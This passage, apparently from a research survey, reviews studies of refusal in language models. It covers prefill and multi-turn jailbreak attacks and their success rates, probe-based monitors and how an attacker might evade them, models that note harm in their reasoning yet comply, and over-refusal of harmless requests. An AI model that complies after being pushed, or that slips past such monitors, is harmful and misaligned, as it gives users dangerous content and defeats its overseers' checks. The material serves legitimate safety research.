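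Traces often look more deliberative than this. Three AI models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three-quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the sampled answers were already on the same side. When a switch did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the same direction as the text. Real deliberation about safety occurs in these models, but rarely.

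This can be reconciled with the evidence that fixing the trace matters, even though gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B appear in both studies, because the studies measure different things. The probe compares different prompts. A model's state right after it reads a prompt varies little between attempts, so it can show which prompts the model tends to refuse, but it can hardly explain why the model refuses a prompt on one attempt and helps on another. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured this variation between attempts at the same prompt, then studied the prompts where it was greatest. Both results can hold if the outcome is largely settled for most prompts when the trace begins, and for a minority depends on the trace, often on its opening.

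In experiments by Ri and colleagues, turning reasoning on did not make any of the four models better overall. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome with and without a reasoning trace. On the rest, with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 were much safer with reasoning switched off, so they trained models to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. They first trained a small classifier to predict which requests a safer model refuses, such as the same model without reasoning. They then used the classifier's predictions to train the reasoning model so that its internal state after the prompt predicts the same refusals. Across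 six models, the share of StrongREJECT's harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse fell from 26.0–67.0% to 2.9–7.1%.

### A collapse at the end, and a collapse at the start

Two other studies followed a refusal signal inside the model token by token. They disagree about where it fails.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, place the failure at the end of the reasoning trace. They trained a probe on the model's last layer at the final token before the answer, using harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. They then applied it to every position in the prompt and trace. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models, then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the trace. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking,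 which did better on safety tests, showed little or no cliff. Ending the reasoning early made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling the 3% of heads that most suppressed the refusal score cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%, which suggests the models still had some ability to refuse.

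Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the failure at the first token the model generates. They compared three distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. From each chat model, they extracted directions in its internal states associated with refusal, then measured how strongly both models' states pointed along them. On harmful prompts, this refusal signal stayed fairly similar in the two models while they processed the request. At the first generated token, it remained strong in the chat model but dropped in the reasoning model, which Yang and colleagues call onset refusal collapse.

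They measured its size by how much the gap between the two signals widened from the last prompt token to the first generated one, as a share of the signals' average magnitude. Over 100 harmful prompts, the gap widened by 189% for R1-8B, 100% for R1-14B and only 20% for R1-7B. (R1-8B and R1-7B are the same distilled Llama and Qwen models that Yamaguchi and colleagues used.)

| | Refusal cliff | Onset refusal collapse |
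|---|---|---|
| Models | About ten reasoning models, including R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B | R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B |
| Instrument | Probe trained on the last layer at the final token before the answer | Refusal directions from a related chat model, averaged over all layers |
| Baseline | The score earlier in the same trace, and well-aligned reasoning models | The related chat model at the same position |
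| Where the signal drops | The markers that close the trace | The first generated token |

The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because the first study included all three models from the second. The instruments and baselines probably explain at least part of it, and each has a weakness.

The probe behind the refusal cliff was trained on harmful requests that were refused and harmless requests that were answered, so it may respond partly to a harmful subject and partly to a coming refusal. It was also trained only on the final position, so its scores elsewhere are extrapolations. The high plateau during the trace could mean that the model represents the request as harmful without being about to refuse it.

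A model can show signs of concern about a harmful request and still answer it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined a small set of unsafe medical requests. Signs of concern appeared while the model was still reading 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, but they also appeared for the six harmful requests it later answered. Refusal language was present during reading in only 5 of the 14 refused cases. During generation, it was present in all 14 and in none of the six that the model answered.

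The baseline for onset refusal collapse has a different problem because a chat model's first token begins its answer, often with the "I" of "I'm sorry", while a reasoning model's first token begins a trace. R1-7B and R1-8B nearly always open their traces with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refuse. This difference should widen the gap at that token even between two models that end up refusing equally often. R1-8B's signal also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts, which again suggests that some of the collapse comes from how these models begin any trace.

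Both findings can still be true. The signal could fall as the model starts the task, recover as the model reasons about what the request involves, and fall again when it starts writing its answer. Each study's method could easily miss the drop the other found. Yin and colleagues rescaled the whole sequence to 100 positions, where a dip lasting one token would be easy to miss. Yang and colleagues' main statistic uses only the two tokens on either side of the point where generation begins.

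In the four models that Ri and colleagues studied, the distance between the internal states of traces that ended in refusal and those that ended in compliance followed a U-shaped curve, largest at the start and end of the trace. The other studies track the level of a signal instead, and a signal can fall in both groups while the distance between them grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that the signal falls from 10 to 5 in traces that end in refusal and from 8 to 1 in traces that end in compliance. The distance has then doubled from 2 to 4, and the outcome has become easier to predict. The signal can therefore drop in both groups at the first token while the outcome is still predictable there. To settle the matter, researchers would have to take both measurements on the same traces, from the last token of the prompt to the first token of the answer.

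### One safety token in two positions

To test whether the drop causes harmful answers, Yang and colleagues also started the reasoning trace with a single safety-related word. This cut R1-8B's rate of harmful answers to the StrongREJECT prompts from 37.4% to 4.5%, and R1-7B's from 49.2% to 20.1%. Longer phrases did not do consistently better.

They then replaced the word with a learned token called SafeToken. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them for R1-8B. The researchers trained SafeToken's list on 1,000 examples and left the rest of the model unchanged. To test whether position matters, they trained a second token with the same data and settings but put it at the start of the user's prompt instead of where reasoning begins.

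| Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | R1-8B | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No added token | 37.3% | 49.2% |
| Learned token at the front of the prompt | 41.9% | 64.9% |
| Learned token at the start of reasoning | 2.2% | 4.8% |

A second set of harmful requests gave the same pattern, with 0.6% for R1-8B when the token was at the start of reasoning and 37.9% when it was at the front of the prompt. Moving this one token has a very large effect. However, the token at the front did worse than no token at all, so its training may have failed because the settings suited the other position. The experiment shows that this method works far better at the start of reasoning, but not that a well-designed instruction at the front of a prompt must fail.

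The token also made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, the test of excessive caution, the error rate rose from 5.2% to 11.6% for R1-8B, from 13.2% to 37.2% for R1-7B, and from 1.6% to 11.2% for Qwen3-8B. Effects on general ability were mixed. On a mathematics competition, R1-8B's score fell from 40.0% to 26.7%, while R1-7B's rose from 46.7% to 53.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to a few answers.

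Protection was weaker against deliberate attacks. For R1-8B, the success rate of an automated attack fell from 62.0% to 25.3%, and that of a set of adversarial prompts fell from 50.8% to 23.2%. Fine-tuning the whole model on safety reasoning lowered those rates to 3.8% and 7.8%, with an XSTest error rate of 25.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that such attacks interfere earlier, when the model is recognizing that a request is harmful. A token that helps the model act on that recognition can do little if the model doesn't recognize the harm.

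*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also found that early intervention was effective, this time in models that reason about images as well as text. A separate model scored each reasoning step, and if the score fell too low, the system inserted a short reminder about safety. Allowing this only in the first one to three steps was usually enough to keep the rest of the output safe. On one benchmark, the attack success rate for R1-Onevision fell from 69.07% to 5.65%.

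That experiment always allowed reminders from the first step, so it shows that early reminders suffice but doesn't test whether later ones would work as well. A successful early intervention also doesn't prove that the original fault was early. Every later token depends on the opening, so intervening at the start can prevent a failure that would otherwise have come at the end. Safety also improved when Yin and colleagues disabled attention heads they had chosen for what those heads did at the last tokens of the trace.

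### Traces and answers that disagree

If models can fail in the step from trace to answer, some traces should contain a case for refusal that the answer doesn't follow. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found many such traces in VisionReasoner, a model that reasons about images. On a set of harmful requests called BBQ-V, the model argued for refusal in 64.5% to 68.1% of its traces but refused in fewer than 1% of its answers. The reverse also happens. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B worked out harmful details in its trace and then declined in its answer, so anyone able to read the trace would still have had the harmful content.

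Mismatches like these limit how well a guard model can infer the answer from the trace alone. They don't show when the model committed to its answer, because a trace can contain objections that didn't affect the outcome.

### Larger models

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and Ri and colleagues say that much larger ones may behave differently. Companies generally don't release the unaltered reasoning traces of their proprietary models, so outside researchers can't use most of these methods on them. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* included two larger commercial systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but with reasoning switched off, so it provides no evidence about their reasoning.

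The best evidence from a much larger model comes from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and shows its reasoning trace. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models requests that involved a conflict of values and told them to leave the values concern out. DeepSeek-R1 complied on all 100 items. In 83 of the traces it raised the concern and then set it aside as a constraint of the task, and in the other 17 the concern never appeared. It never objected before complying.

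So small distilled copies are not the only models that identify a problem and proceed anyway. These were not harmful requests of the usual kind, though, and reading finished traces can't show whether the outcome was still undecided when the concern came up. A developer could test this by resampling, which requires only the original traces and the ability to restart the model from a chosen sentence, not access to its internal states.

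## Getting a model to stop partway through an answer

An aligned model rarely stops writing a harmful answer once it has started. The chance that it refuses at a given point, if it hasn't already, is high at the start of an answer or early in a reasoning trace, and falls close to zero soon after. Developers can make later refusals more likely either by training the model to stop mid-answer or by leaving the model unchanged and having it judge the exchange again while it writes.

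### Training on answers that begin badly

Safety training can bring the probability of a harmful answer to zero just by ruling out its first token. Qi and colleagues point out that the later tokens may remain as likely as before if the first one does appear. Their stricter aim is to keep the harmful continuation improbable after any number of harmful tokens.

Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the instruction, as in ordinary safety training. Otherwise, the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer came between them. Only the refusal counted towards the training error, so the model was trained to break off a harmful answer but not to write one. To keep the model useful, they gave 80% of the weight in training to ordinary instructions, paired with the original model's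 own answers.

They then ran the prefill test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the 330 instructions in HEx-PHI.

| Harmful tokens before the model takes over | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against attacks that work through the prompt, although the training examples contained none. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the success rate of an automated search for adversarial text fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. On ordinary instructions, the original Llama model won 51.8% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, and the retrained one won 49.5%.

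All four depths in the table lie within the 100 tokens that the training covered, and the protection weakens beyond that range. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a version of Gemma-2-9B with this kind of training refused only 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the set of requests. Fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions also cut the same model's refusal rate at 100 tokens from about 90% to 10%, so a developer who adapts such a model to a new task could accidentally remove its late refusals.

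Methods other than recovery examples can also reach later tokens. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* lowered the probability of unsafe tokens well past the opening of an answer. It also made models more robust in prefill tests, an improvement the paper attributes to this effect on later tokens.

### Harmful passages inside a refusal

An answer can also go wrong after a good beginning. Lyu and colleagues, who found that a harmful passage in the middle of a refusal usually leads a model to abandon the refusal, trained models against this case. For each training example, they cut a refusal at 32 random points and added the same 50-token harmful passage at each cut. They then scored the 32 partial answers:

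Φ = H − R

H is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to more of the harmful text. R is the same average for whichever of four short refusals the model finds most probable. A high score means the model tends more toward continuing the harmful text than refusing. The model then learned to refuse starting from the partial answer with the highest score. The idea comes from adversarial training, in which a model learns from the inputs that currently make it fail.

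The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gives harmful answers after each of three kinds of further training. In each test, the model continues from a harmful passage of 25 or 100 tokens, placed either inside a refusal or at the start of the answer.

| Further training | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
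| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusals from the worst of 32 positions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training a model to stop after a harmful opening only partly teaches it to stop when the harmful passage comes later. Training on the worst position closes most of that gap with little loss of performance on openings, at least for Llama-2. The trade-off was less favourable for Gemma-2-9B. After a harmful opening of 25 tokens, 13.8% of answers from the version trained on the worst position were harmful, compared with 7.1% from the version trained on openings. At 100 tokens, the figures were 29.2% and 22.6%. Searching for the worst position also adds computation, since scoring 32 partial answers against one harmful continuation and four refusals means up to 160 short continuations per training example.

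Lyu and colleagues also report that the success rate of the automated search for adversarial prompt text fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The higher figure is for the original model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the worst position and how much from the additional safety training. They present the method as a first approximation rather than a finished defence.

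### Taking text back

Retraction training lets a model withdraw the harmful beginning of an answer, which recovery training leaves in place. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) taught models to write a special reset token when an answer turned unsafe. Software then returns only the text after that token. The earlier text stays in the model's input while it writes the replacement, which may help it produce something safer.

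After supervised fine-tuning on examples with resets, Llama-3-8B used the reset token in only 0.2% of its answers to 1,033 safety-test prompts. Zhang and colleagues then applied DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some pairs had a preferred answer that reset after an unsafe passage, and others had a rejected answer that reset after a safe one. The reset rate rose to 49.9%, and 1.5% of the final answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, 6.1% of final answers were unsafe with resets and 10.8% without.

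A reset rate of one in two looks far too high when only about one answer in twenty would otherwise have been unsafe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes resets after a safe beginning. It may also have started badly more often than before, because in the pairs that encouraged resets, even the preferred answer began with an unsafe passage. On the safety-test prompts, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second and reduced the amount of useful text produced per second by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown while keeping a similar level of safety. On prompts unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

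In the prefill test, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 85.0% without resets to 2.6% with them. Zhang and colleagues also built an attack to keep the reset token improbable at every position. It succeeded 21.0% of the time against the model with resets and 73.0% against the model without them. An attack tailored to a defence is not always the hardest test of it. An existing attack that writes long, natural-sounding prompts succeeded 37.0% of the time against the model with resets, although its designers did not have resets in mind.

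A full reset is wasteful when the fault comes late, because it discards pages of good text along with one bad sentence. In *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), the model marks and replaces only the faulty part. Each type of violation can have its own marker, so an operator can make some corrections more likely than others. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplify this in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, where the model outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, then continues writing. The software holds back a small buffer of text so it can remove those tokens before the user sees them.

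Sel and colleagues made their training examples by inserting harmful passages into complete, safe answers, so they knew exactly where the model should resume. They then used reinforcement learning, with a second model judging each result. An answer free of violations and a successful correction each earned a reward of 1. A failed correction earned −0.2, a needless one −0.5, and a violation the model left in place −1. Because a successful correction earned the same reward as a clean answer, the model had little incentive to avoid the violation in the first place.

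The method nevertheless made violations rare in the final text. Across five Gemma and Llama models, the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. When harmful material appeared partway through, the rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. Supervised training alone had already lowered this second rate to 3–6%, so reinforcement learning didn't reduce it further. General ability barely changed, and training took about 800 GPU-hours per model.

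Sel and colleagues also tested how much the position of a retraction matters. Attacks on one of their models succeeded 1% of the time when the model could retract at any point in its answer. The rate rose to 7% when they blocked retraction only in the middle of the answer, and to 18% when they blocked it everywhere. Blocking it only in the middle therefore removed about a third of the benefit of retraction (6 of 17 percentage points).

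### Judging the answer again in a side branch

Recovery and retraction both depend on retraining the model. *Any-Depth Alignment*, from researchers at ByteDance and three universities, leaves the model unchanged and adds a check that runs while it writes:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the system copies the unfinished answer into a side branch. It reuses calculations that the model has already stored, so the model doesn't have to process the text again.
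2. In the branch, the system adds the assistant header. The model is now in the position it would occupy at the start of a new answer, except that its input includes the half-written one.
3. In the version called rethinking, the model writes up to 20 tokens in the branch, and the system looks for a refusal among them. In the probe version, the model writes nothing, and a linear probe reads its internal state at one of the header tokens.
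4. If the check finds a refusal or classifies the text as harmful, the system stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the branch, and the main answer continues unaffected.

A linear probe gives each number in the internal state a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·s + b))

Here s is the internal state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe this simple works only if harmful and harmless cases already lie on different sides of a flat boundary in the model's internal space. Whether they do depends heavily on which token the probe reads.

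### Why the header works and a newline does not

To compare tokens, the researchers collected about 22,000 harmless answers and 11,000 harmful ones and kept at most the first 500 tokens of each. Every 25 tokens, they recorded the model's state at the last token it had written and at an inserted header. Probes on the header classified more than 99.5% of unseen cases correctly in every model family they tried. Probes on the last written token were consistently less accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the header states of harmful and harmless answers moved further apart as the answers grew longer, while the states at the last written token became more mixed.

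Shallow alignment explains this. During safety training, the model repeatedly has to choose between helping and refusing immediately after the header, so it learns to combine the evidence for that choice at the header. At an ordinary token in the middle of a sentence, the model is mainly predicting the next word, and its state there presumably reflects that task more than any judgement about the whole answer.

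Measurements of Gemma-2's internal features support this explanation. As the model processed a harmful passage, several features associated with refusal were almost inactive, then rose sharply at the inserted header, especially at the token that names the model as the speaker. This illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it, because it was one worked example and the tool for finding the features came from the base version of Gemma-2.

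The researchers also tried inserting different tokens with Llama-3.1-8B. The role token, which names the speaker, generally worked best. Other special tokens from the header, including the marker that ends a turn, also gave a much clearer signal than a newline. This fits the explanation, since newlines appear throughout both harmless and harmful text, and safety training doesn't teach the model to make a decision at each one.

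The end of a line or paragraph is therefore a poor breakpoint for reading the model's own state unless the system adds a header there. With a header, a check can run at any point, even in the middle of a sentence. The start of a new turn already contains a header, so the system can take a reading there without inserting one. The paper also suggests adding a header just before an agent's tool call runs, but leaves that for future work. Outside guard models, by contrast, judge the text itself, and a complete sentence may well be easier for them to judge than a fragment.

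*Any-Depth Alignment* compared the header with only a single written token, and written tokens may still be useful if a probe uses several of them together. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) trains a probe on the average of the model's states over the first few tokens generated after a prefill. Averaging can smooth out the peculiarities of individual words.

### Refusal rates by depth

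*Any-Depth Alignment* tested its method deep into harmful answers. Well-aligned models seldom write long harmful texts, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four sets of harmful prompts. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers gave the first part of each answer to the model under test and checked whether it refused within the next 50 tokens, or whether the added check stopped it. On AdvBench, starting the answer with 25 harmful tokens cut the refusal rates of unprotected models from nearly 100% to below 10%.

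The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens, with the range across the four sets. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that each added check stopped.

| Protection | Refused or stopped after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless requests stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | – |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | – |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
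| Llama Guard 4, a guard model | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a guard model | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Inserted header, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Inserted header, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

Gemma-2-9B on its own refused 14.0% of the harmless XSTest requests, and users would still get those refusals. On seven ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, the probe stopped between 0% and 1.8% of answers, while Llama Guard 4 stopped up to 13.2% on one of them. The probe's catch rate stayed close to 100% in all the open models up to 2,500 tokens into an answer.

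Both guard models also did well on the harmful texts, so the probe's main advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and uses less time and memory. For models with 8 billion parameters, one probe check took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, however long the answer was. A guard model needed almost 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to read a 10,000-token answer. Checking a 2,500-token answer every 100 tokens with the probe would add about 0.6 seconds. Rethinking takes more computation, since writing 20 extra tokens for every 100 makes the model generate up to a fifth more text.

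Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was the only large commercial model in the tests. Outsiders can't read its internal states, so the researchers could use only rethinking. They approximated the inserted header by starting a new assistant message. Without rethinking, Claude's refusal rate on AdvBench was below 25% after 100 harmful tokens, and across all four sets it fell towards 0–15% at greater depths. With rethinking, the rate was at least 90% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens.

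Rethinking depends on how well safety training has taught the model to refuse. The researchers also tested four automated attacks on the prompt, with a check every 25 tokens. On AdvBench requests, rethinking cut the average success rate from 72.0% to 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 98.0% to 60.0% for Ministral-8B. The probe cut it to 2.0% for both, so Ministral's internal state evidently contained a signal that its behaviour didn't reflect. These rates count an attack as stopped if any check fired, even after hundreds of harmful tokens, so they don't show how much a user would already have read.

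### Does the signal hold at any depth?

The probe's training texts ended at 500 tokens, so its success at 2,500 shows that it generalizes to longer texts. But these tests increase depth and the amount of harmful text together. At 2,500 tokens, the probe has 2,500 tokens of mostly explicit harmful material to draw on, which probably makes its task easier than at 25. A harder test would put 2,400 harmless tokens before 100 harmful ones, a case the published results don't cover.

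The requests were also harmful from the outset, so a check could pass without assessing the answer at all. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained probes to read a model's state at the last token of the prompt. In four small models, they separated AdvBench requests from ordinary instructions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. A prefill can't alter that state, because the model computes it before reaching any of the supplied answer. A monitor reading only the prompt could therefore do very well on at least the AdvBench part of the depth tests. (It would be less reliable elsewhere, since the probe from one model gave unsafe requests in a different style an average score of only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench.)

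The growing separation between harmful and harmless headers suggests that the written answer adds information, but a probe could also separate them by learning to recognise one model's style. The harmful training texts came from the same fine-tuned GPT model as the harmful prefills in the tests, while the harmless texts came from other sources, and style becomes easier to recognise as a text grows longer. Style can't explain everything, because the probe also detected most of the successful prompt attacks, where the model under test wrote the harmful text itself.

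The concern is more serious after fine-tuning. The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B further on harmless instructions and kept using the original probe. After 1,000 steps, the probe still stopped more than 99% of answers with a 100-token harmful prefill. But the success rate of one prompt attack rose from 2% before the additional training to 34% after 100 steps and 50% after 500. Using the original model's weights for the check reduced these rates only to 16% and 38%. The prefill test showed almost none of this decline, so a near-perfect score on it is weak evidence that the probe will catch harmful text the model writes itself.

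Kwon's experiments also bear on what a refusal in the side branch means. Under a prefill, replacing the model's internal state at the start of its answer with an average state from harmful prompts restored refusal in 100% of cases. A control using an average state from *harmless* prompts had the same result, so breaking the continuation was enough to restore refusal without a reminder of the harm.

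Inserting a header also interrupts the answer, so a model that then refuses may be responding afresh to the original request without having evaluated the half-written answer. The low rate of false alarms doesn't show which is happening, because a model that started afresh on a harmless request would help anyway. The distinction makes no practical difference when the request is plainly harmful, but it matters when the request looks innocent and the harm appears only later in the answer, because a model responding afresh would not refuse.

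No independent group appears to have repeated the refusal-by-depth curves, but a newer study supports part of the account. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) examined harmful prefills in recent open models, including Qwen3.5-4B and a small Gemma 4. It translated the models' internal states into vocabulary and measured how strongly each state pointed towards refusal words, such as "cannot", and harm words, such as "illegal". Both signals weakened as the prefill grew longer. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level found in harmless conversations, while the harm signal remained above that level.

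This agrees with the claim that a model can retain information about harm after it has stopped refusing. It also suggests that the signal may not be equally strong at every depth, although the two studies measured different tokens. Yang, Zhao and Li measured the tokens of the answer itself, where *Any-Depth Alignment* also found the signal less clear.

Their own defence records both signals at the original header, before the harmful text begins, and pushes the refusal signal back up whenever it drops too far. The defence substantially reduced attack success, with little effect on harmless requests. But it switches on only if the model detects some risk at that header, so it offers no protection when the prompt contains no sign of what will follow.

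The evidence for the inserted header also doesn't cover deliberate evasion. The four prompt attacks in *Any-Depth Alignment* targeted the model's ordinary behaviour, not the check. An attacker who knew about the probe could look for harmful answers that leave the header state looking harmless, and the reported rates don't show how often that would succeed. Zhang and colleagues tested retraction against this kind of evasion, and their model still produced harmful answers in about a fifth of cases.

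## How refusal changes over many turns and long contexts

A model gets a new chance to refuse at each turn of a conversation. The turn adds an assistant header, where the model's internal signal of harm is strong, and the model starts an answer that contains no words of compliance yet. If only the header mattered, a model should refuse a request as often at the tenth turn as at the first.

But the model also reads everything earlier in the conversation. By the tenth turn, its input may include answers that already gave the user part of what they wanted, and it may keep complying, much as it continues a harmful opening within a single answer.

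Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time and makes each decision independently. After six turns, 47% of conversations would contain at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.9⁶), but the share of safe answers at each turn would still be 90%. If that share falls in later turns, something about the conversation must be changing the model's decisions.

### Safe answers by turn number

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured that share over unusually long conversations. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a guard model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every answer safe or unsafe. For each model and request, they built ten trees of six-answer conversations, with two versions of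 every message, and scored each tree in full. They also sampled 2,500 conversations of 51 answers for each model and request.

| Model and request | Safe, 1st answer | Safe, 6th answer | Safe, 51st answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
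| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These models' later answers clearly depended on the earlier turns. In every row, at least two-thirds of the total fall had happened by the sixth answer. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the cause is harder to identify because the number of turns, the user's repetition and the model's concessions all increase together. They found that the simulated user's messages generally became less harmful while the model's answers kept getting worse, so more explicit requests can't be the whole explanation. However, a follow-up that looks harmless alone can still serve the original aim. The adversarial history may also have influenced the guard model's verdicts.

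Medical conversations show a similar early drop. *TAF-MED* (2026) examined 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe answers was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 1,565 turned unsafe at the second turn and 224 at the third. For conversations that were still safe, the chance of turning unsafe was about 54% at the second turn and 17% at the third (224 of the remaining 1,350). The lower chance at the third turn may only reflect which conversations were still safe by then, as with any falling hazard rate.

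About a fifth of the conversations that were unsafe at the second turn returned to a safe answer at the third, so a model can decide differently at a new turn, though by then the user already had the unsafe guidance. The content of the second message also mattered. After a safe first answer, 79.9% of second answers were unsafe when the user made a comparison with other people, but only 21.5% were when the user asked about pharmacies or obtaining a drug. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese medical dialogues, the largest drop also came at the second turn, with median safety scores of about 9.5, 6.5 and 5.5 over three turns.

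Refusals can become more common in longer conversations too. When *SAGE* (2025), a framework for automated safety tests, raised its limit from five turns to seven, the refusal rate rose from 49.7% to 58.8% for Llama-2 models and from 13.8% to 19.7% for GPT-4o, but barely changed for Mistral models. The overall rate of unsafe results also rose, from 5.7% to 7.9%. Both outcomes have more chances to occur in a longer conversation, so we can't tell from these totals whether refusal became more or less likely at any given turn.

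### The same request after one earlier exchange

A cleaner test keeps the final request identical and varies only what precedes it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) did this with nine commercial models and 60 questions, each asking for a negative opinion about a type of institution. The model received the question alone, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, or after a more extreme version of the request that was meant to be refused. Each combination ran ten times, and an answer counted as compliance only if two AI judges agreed.

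| Model | Complied, asked directly | Complied, after a harmless question | Complied, after the extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
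| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

One harmless exchange before the question lowered every model's compliance, by 17.8 percentage points on average. The effect of an earlier refusal varied by model. To separate the effect of the refusal from that of moving to a smaller request, Jordan also placed a refused request on an unrelated topic before the question. This raised compliance by 16.8 points for Opus 5 and 10.7 for Opus 4.5, but significantly lowered it for five other models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points.

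When Opus 5 supplied part of what the extreme version asked for, it then complied with the smaller request at least 97% of the time, compared with 42.3% after a full refusal. This is consistent with earlier compliance carrying forward, but the model may have been more willing to answer those particular questions from the start.

Because opinions about institutions differ greatly from dangerous instructions, Jordan ran a second test on requests from public safety benchmarks. It used 399 pairings of a model with a request it refused only some of the time. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as code or instructions. A harmless first question no longer reduced compliance, but an unrelated refusal still did in every model with at least 20 such requests, including Opus 5. The test left out the most harmful requests and ran each combination only once, so its evidence is weaker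 and applies only to borderline cases.

An early refusal may not protect the rest of a conversation if the user continues. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) studied users who clarify their intent over several turns and found that conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores regardless of how safe the first answer was. Its statistical analysis did find that a safer first answer predicted a safer conversation overall, so testing the first turn is informative, but it is a poor substitute for testing later turns.

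### Long harmless context

Refusal rates can also change when the context grows without any pressure from the user. *When Refusals Fail* gave four models the same harmful tasks, which required several tool calls, and placed up to 200,000 tokens of random text after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed little until the context approached the model's maximum length, then jumped. GPT-5 refused very often at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens.

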